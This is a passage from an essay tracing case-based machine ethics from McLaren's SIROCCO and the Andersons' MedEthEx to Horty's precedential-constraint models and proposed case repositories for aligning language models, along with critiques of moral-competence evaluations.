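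Much of SIROCCO's technology looks obsolete. It depended on hand-built representations, whereas current language models can read the board's opinions as published. This limitation was still common in 2020, when Tolmeijer and colleagues found that about three in four of the systems they surveyed needed some manual preparation of their input. Machine learning can now do much of this work, and probably much of the retrieval too. Reasoning by cases is still valuable however the cases are found, just as lawyers kept citing precedents after they got better search engines.

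### McLaren's claim to be a founder

McLaren has a strong claim to have helped build the first working systems in machine ethics. The two earliest papers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey are Ashley and McLaren's 1994 paper on Truth-Teller and McLaren's 2003 paper on SIROCCO, a program he had developed by 1999. Because the survey excluded books, theses and purely theoretical work, it cannot show who first had the idea of a moral machine.

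Others were writing about that idea before 1994. Wallach and colleagues cite a 1991 work by Gips, Clarke's 1993 and 1994 articles on Asimov's laws of robotics, and a 1992 work by Danielson, which they cite for the name "Artificial Morality".

"Pioneer" therefore describes McLaren better than "founder". He contributed to two of the collections that helped establish the field, but later researchers organised it using concepts that came largely from other people. Both surveys use Moor's levels of ethical agent and the division between top-down and bottom-up approaches, and McLaren's programs do not fit easily into these categories.

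## Later proposals to align AI through cases and precedents

McLaren's programs used past cases to inform a person, who then had to decide. In precedent-based alignment, decided cases guide an AI system's own behaviour, with or without written rules. The Andersons' medical program MedEthEx was a step in this direction because it gave verdicts.

### A rule learned from four cases

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wanted a program to use cases on which ethicists agree to learn a rule for deciding which duty is stronger when duties conflict. The philosopher W. D. Ross had held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. But he offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case.

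MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A patient refuses a treatment, and the health worker who recommended it must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life and respecting the patient's autonomy. The ethicist training the program rates each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2. The program subtracts the wrong option's ratings from the right one's, so a positive difference means that the duty favours the right option. It learned from these four cases:

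| The patient refuses | Right option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine for some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the mistaken belief that the cancer is gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
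| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program then looked for a set of conditions such that each of the four cases met at least one of them. None of the cases' reversals, in which the wrong option takes the place of the right one, could meet any. Writing *H*, *B* and *A* for the differences in harm, benefit and autonomy, it learned to prefer one option to the other if at least one of these conditions holds:

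- *A* ≥ 3
- *H* ≥ −1, *B* ≥ −3 and *A* ≥ −1
- *H* ≥ 1 and *A* ≥ −2
- *B* ≥ 3 and *A* ≥ −2

In practice, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or lose a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it. Suppose a patient panics and refuses a treatment that would prevent some harm but not improve quality of life. None of the four cases has these ratings. For trying again, *H* = 2, *B* = 0 and *A* = −2, which meets the third condition, so MedEthEx recommends trying again.

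The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of ratings: three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The learned rule covers all of them and accepts the patient's refusal in 11. Four cases were enough to learn the rule largely because most of the judgment had already gone into the ratings. If a patient's family may have pressed him to refuse treatment on religious grounds, someone must decide whether his choice is free before MedEthEx can help. Anderson and colleagues designed an interface that asks the user questions and turns the answers into ratings, but ethicists still have to supply the knowledge behind the questions.

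The article cites neither McLaren nor Ashley, although McLaren's account of his programs appeared in the same issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The projects are similar in that they deal with how cases give content to principles, but this is not evidence of influence.

### From advice to action

Anderson and colleagues saw an advisory program as a first step towards machines that follow ethical principles themselves. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) call their later approach "case-supported principle-based behavior". A system repeatedly ranks its possible actions using a principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree, then takes the top one. They had already built a prototype in a small robot that reminded people to take medicine. An overseer entered when the medicine was due and how much harm a missed dose could cause,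 and the robot adjusted the ratings of its duties as time passed.

Anderson and Anderson cite McLaren's 2003 paper. They describe his work as close to pure casuistry and note that it predicts which principles and cases are relevant without making judgements. They argue that a system needs a general rule, because nobody could define which actions are preferable by listing every instance. McLaren did not rely on a complete list either, since SIROCCO used resemblance to get from old cases to new ones. The Andersons present his work as a contrast to their own and do not credit it as a source.

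Their program GenEth, which learns the principles, starts without a list of ethically relevant features and builds one with an ethicist. If the ethicist describes driving cases using only the car's speed and respect for the driver's autonomy, a driver rushing a passenger to hospital and a driver speeding for no reason could look identical. Yet the ethicist wants the car to take control only from the second. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature, such as preventing harm to the passenger, or rate the existing features more finely. This partly answers the criticism that whoever describes a case has already decided which facts matter. But GenEth can expose the missing fact only if someone enters both cases.

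Anderson and Anderson tested the learned principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them worked on the project and agreed every time; without that person's answers, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions used cases the system had learned from, so the test is better evidence that outside ethicists shared the judgements behind the principles than that the principles handle new cases well. Patients' refusal of treatment, the subject of MedEthEx, caused the most disagreement, though a majority sided with the system on every question.

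Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a system like the Andersons' must handle conflicting intuitions. They propose deriving principles from formal conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent. Awad, Anderson and colleagues, in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, still learn principles from cases but collect the judgements from the public. This makes the principles more representative but does not remove the conflicts, since members of the public probably disagree at least as much as ethicists do.

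### Precedents as constraints

Courts in common law countries can use earlier decisions without first turning them into a general rule like MedEthEx's. One explanation of how they do this is precedential constraint, the rule that a new decision must be consistent with the priorities set by earlier ones. The philosopher John Horty developed a formal version called the reason model. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes a precedent in this model as consisting of the facts, the outcome and a reason. The reason is a set of facts favouring the outcome that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh the facts favouring the opposite outcome.

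Ilaria Canavotto has worked with Horty and Eric Pacuit on applying this model to machine ethics. In a talk abstract published by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, she explains that it lets people build up normative information piece by piece, in response to particular circumstances, and suggests a robot childminder as a possible application. Suppose such a robot has seen parents make two decisions about whether a child may play outside, and now faces a third request:

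| Request | For | Against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | Homework finished | Raining | Allow, because homework is finished |
| Second precedent | Friend visiting | Nearly bedtime | Refuse, because it is nearly bedtime |
| New case | Homework finished; friend visiting | Raining; nearly bedtime | Undecided |

In the first precedent, finished homework outweighs rain, and in the second, bedtime outweighs a visiting friend. In the new case, the robot cannot refuse the request because of the rain alone, since that would rank rain above finished homework. It also cannot allow the request because of the friend alone, since that would rank the friend above bedtime. It could still allow the request because the homework is finished or refuse it because of bedtime, because neither precedent compares those two reasons.

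If a parent now refuses because of bedtime, the decision ranks bedtime above finished homework. The next time a child with finished homework asks to go out at bedtime, the robot must refuse unless some new fact favours the child.

In general, let *X* be the reason for a decision, and *Y* any set of facts in that case favouring the other side. The decision establishes *Y* < *X*, meaning that *X* has priority over *Y*. It also establishes *Y* < *Z* for any *Z* that contains *X* and further facts on the same side. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it gives each of two reasons priority over the other. A new decision is acceptable if adding it to a consistent collection keeps the collection consistent.

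Truth-Teller also compares the strength of reasons, but it uses fixed criteria such as trust and duty. In the reason model, priorities come entirely from people's past decisions, so two families could give the same robot different priorities. Someone still has to list the relevant facts for the robot and say which side each one supports. That can depend on the situation, since rain might count in favour of going out if the child has new boots.

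Horty also formulated a result model, which does not depend on the stated reason. Under this model, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, a precedent settles a new case only if all the differences make the new case at least as strong for the same outcome. In the paper's example of conflicting decisions, a plaintiff wins one case, but the defendant wins another in which the plaintiff's position is stronger. A third case may then fall under both precedents, which require opposite outcomes. Two parents could easily create such a conflict, and the robot would need a further rule to resolve it, such as following the later decision.

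This research owes something to Ashley's work on law. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) credits CATO, a legal program that Vincent Aleven developed with Ashley, with inspiring several formal accounts of precedential constraint. That doesn't show that Truth-Teller or SIROCCO influenced this research. Canavotto's abstract also refers to research on AI and law and mentions neither ethics program, although such a short text would leave out most of its sources.

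*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds a priority ordering among reasons to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A moral authority's feedback guides the agent's moral decisions, and the agent can then choose among actions that comply with its moral constraints. If a trained component estimates which actions are safe, someone must also set a threshold for what counts as safe enough, because ranking harm avoidance above convenience does not determine whether a one in a thousand chance of harm is acceptable.

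### Case repositories for language models

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting cases that show how a language model should respond to users. They meant this to complement constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. Principles like "be helpful" and "avoid harm" don't specify what to do when a user asks for legal advice, much as "public health and safety" doesn't specify what to do about a drum of chemicals.

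Feng and colleagues began with 33 legal questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game company, which sells user data and shows ads, asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts considered five types of response:

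- warning that the question violates the content policy;
- declining to answer and recommending a professional;
- giving general advice;
- giving a specific answer that cites facts;
- asking a follow-up question.

The experts discussed which responses would be appropriate and which facts affected their choice. For the game company, the relevant facts included where it operated, whether minors played the game and what its advertisers did with data. Feng and colleagues then had GPT-4 write new versions of the question, changing one fact at a time. In one set of three versions, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company.

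Members of the public would then rate how appropriate each response was and how likely it was to harm the person asking or others with the same question. They could also edit the cases to correct errors or add details. The repository would store the cases with these judgements, and a model could use them as precedents for a new question. The cases would not be trained into a particular model, so several models could use the same repository.

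The proposal is more developed as a method for collecting cases than for controlling a model. Feng and colleagues left to future work any testing of the repository's performance and consistency across models, so their paper does not show that precedents improve a model's behaviour. Two of them, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, also wrote a 2023 paper on using "case law grounding" to align people's and AI systems' judgements about socially constructed concepts.

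The GPT-4 variations change how the company's size is described as well as the advertisers' practices. The original company has "millions of users", while one version has only "a wide user base" and another "a large footprint". Some American privacy laws apply only to companies that handle data about a minimum number of people, so the wording could affect whether those laws apply. If the public rated the versions differently, it would be hard to tell whether the advertisers' practices were the cause.

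A rating of 4 out of 5, like a choice in the Moral Machine survey, comes without the reasons included in a Board of Ethical Review opinion. The experts' dimensions partly make up for this, but someone still has to work out which response each dimension supports. For example, sharing data with advertisers might make a specific legal answer more useful, or it might make referral to a lawyer more important.

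Feng and colleagues place their work in the tradition of casuistry and common law. They cite surveys of case-based reasoning from the 1990s, but neither McLaren nor Ashley. They use the word "operationalized" for putting case-based reasoning into practice, not for McLaren's links between principles and facts, so the word is not evidence of a connection. The two projects overlap considerably, but there is no documented influence.

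### Agreement on cases and agreement on reasons

Arguments for using precedents in alignment have become more explicitly legal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an argument by researchers on case-based alignment that people can often agree about a particular case even when they could not agree on a broad principle or how to apply it. A model could therefore learn from a collection of specific agreements without imposing the principles of an AI company or a majority. The argument draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's defence of reasoning by analogy. The work's author has since begun collaborating with these researchers, so it is an informed account of the approach but not an independent assessment.

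The argument is plausible for the decided cases. Two people might agree that a model should not draft a threatening letter to a tenant, one because the threat is illegal and the other because it is cruel. But they may disagree about a letter that is cruel but legal. Their earlier agreement does not determine whether the model should draft the second letter, and a model that generalises from that agreement will in effect apply one person's reason over the other's.

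Horty's result model suits people who agree only on outcomes, but it settles relatively few new cases because each must be at least as strong as a precedent in every respect. His reason model can settle more because a judge may identify a few facts as decisive, but people must then agree on which facts those were. A repository with ratings alone is closer to the result model. Asking the public for reasons would make its cases more useful as precedents, but it would probably also reveal disagreements that the ratings hide.

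### What people still have to decide

Describing cases takes much less work now that models can process prose, but people must still choose the cases, judge them and decide what makes them alike. Feng and colleagues partly recognise this, noting that case law belongs mainly to Western legal systems and that they want future workshops to include experts in other traditions. Their choice of sources also matters, because people who post legal questions on Reddit have already realised they have a legal problem, whereas many chatbot users have not.

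An inexperienced technician would have this difficulty with SIROCCO, and most tests of language models do not measure it. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, covers 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' moral competence. Almost all the papers gave models scenarios in which the researchers had already highlighted the morally relevant features. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. They judged that only one paper required models to pick out the relevant details from a raw stream of information.

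A model could therefore do very well on these tests and still miss an ethical problem in a long email exchange about drum samples. Precedents would not help much with this, because the model must recognise that the exchange raises a public safety question before it can look for similar cases. A system could check every conversation against its precedents, but it would still have to find the relevant sentence among hundreds about labels and delivery dates.

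Snoswell and colleagues also object to the common practice of scoring models against a reference answer, as 52 of the papers did. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so researchers should assess whether a model's judgements are reasonable, well justified and consistent across similar situations. Precedential constraint can test one kind of consistency exactly. But a robot that consistently put neat handwriting above a child's safety would pass, so someone would still have to judge whether its priorities were reasonable.

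Feng and colleagues' fifth type of response, a follow-up question, could help when a user leaves out something important. In their example, the model asks whether the mobile game is intended primarily for children, which the owner had not mentioned. The experts had already identified the involvement of minors as important in this case. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether models can recognise that they need more information, so there is little evidence on how often a model would ask such a question without the experts' help.
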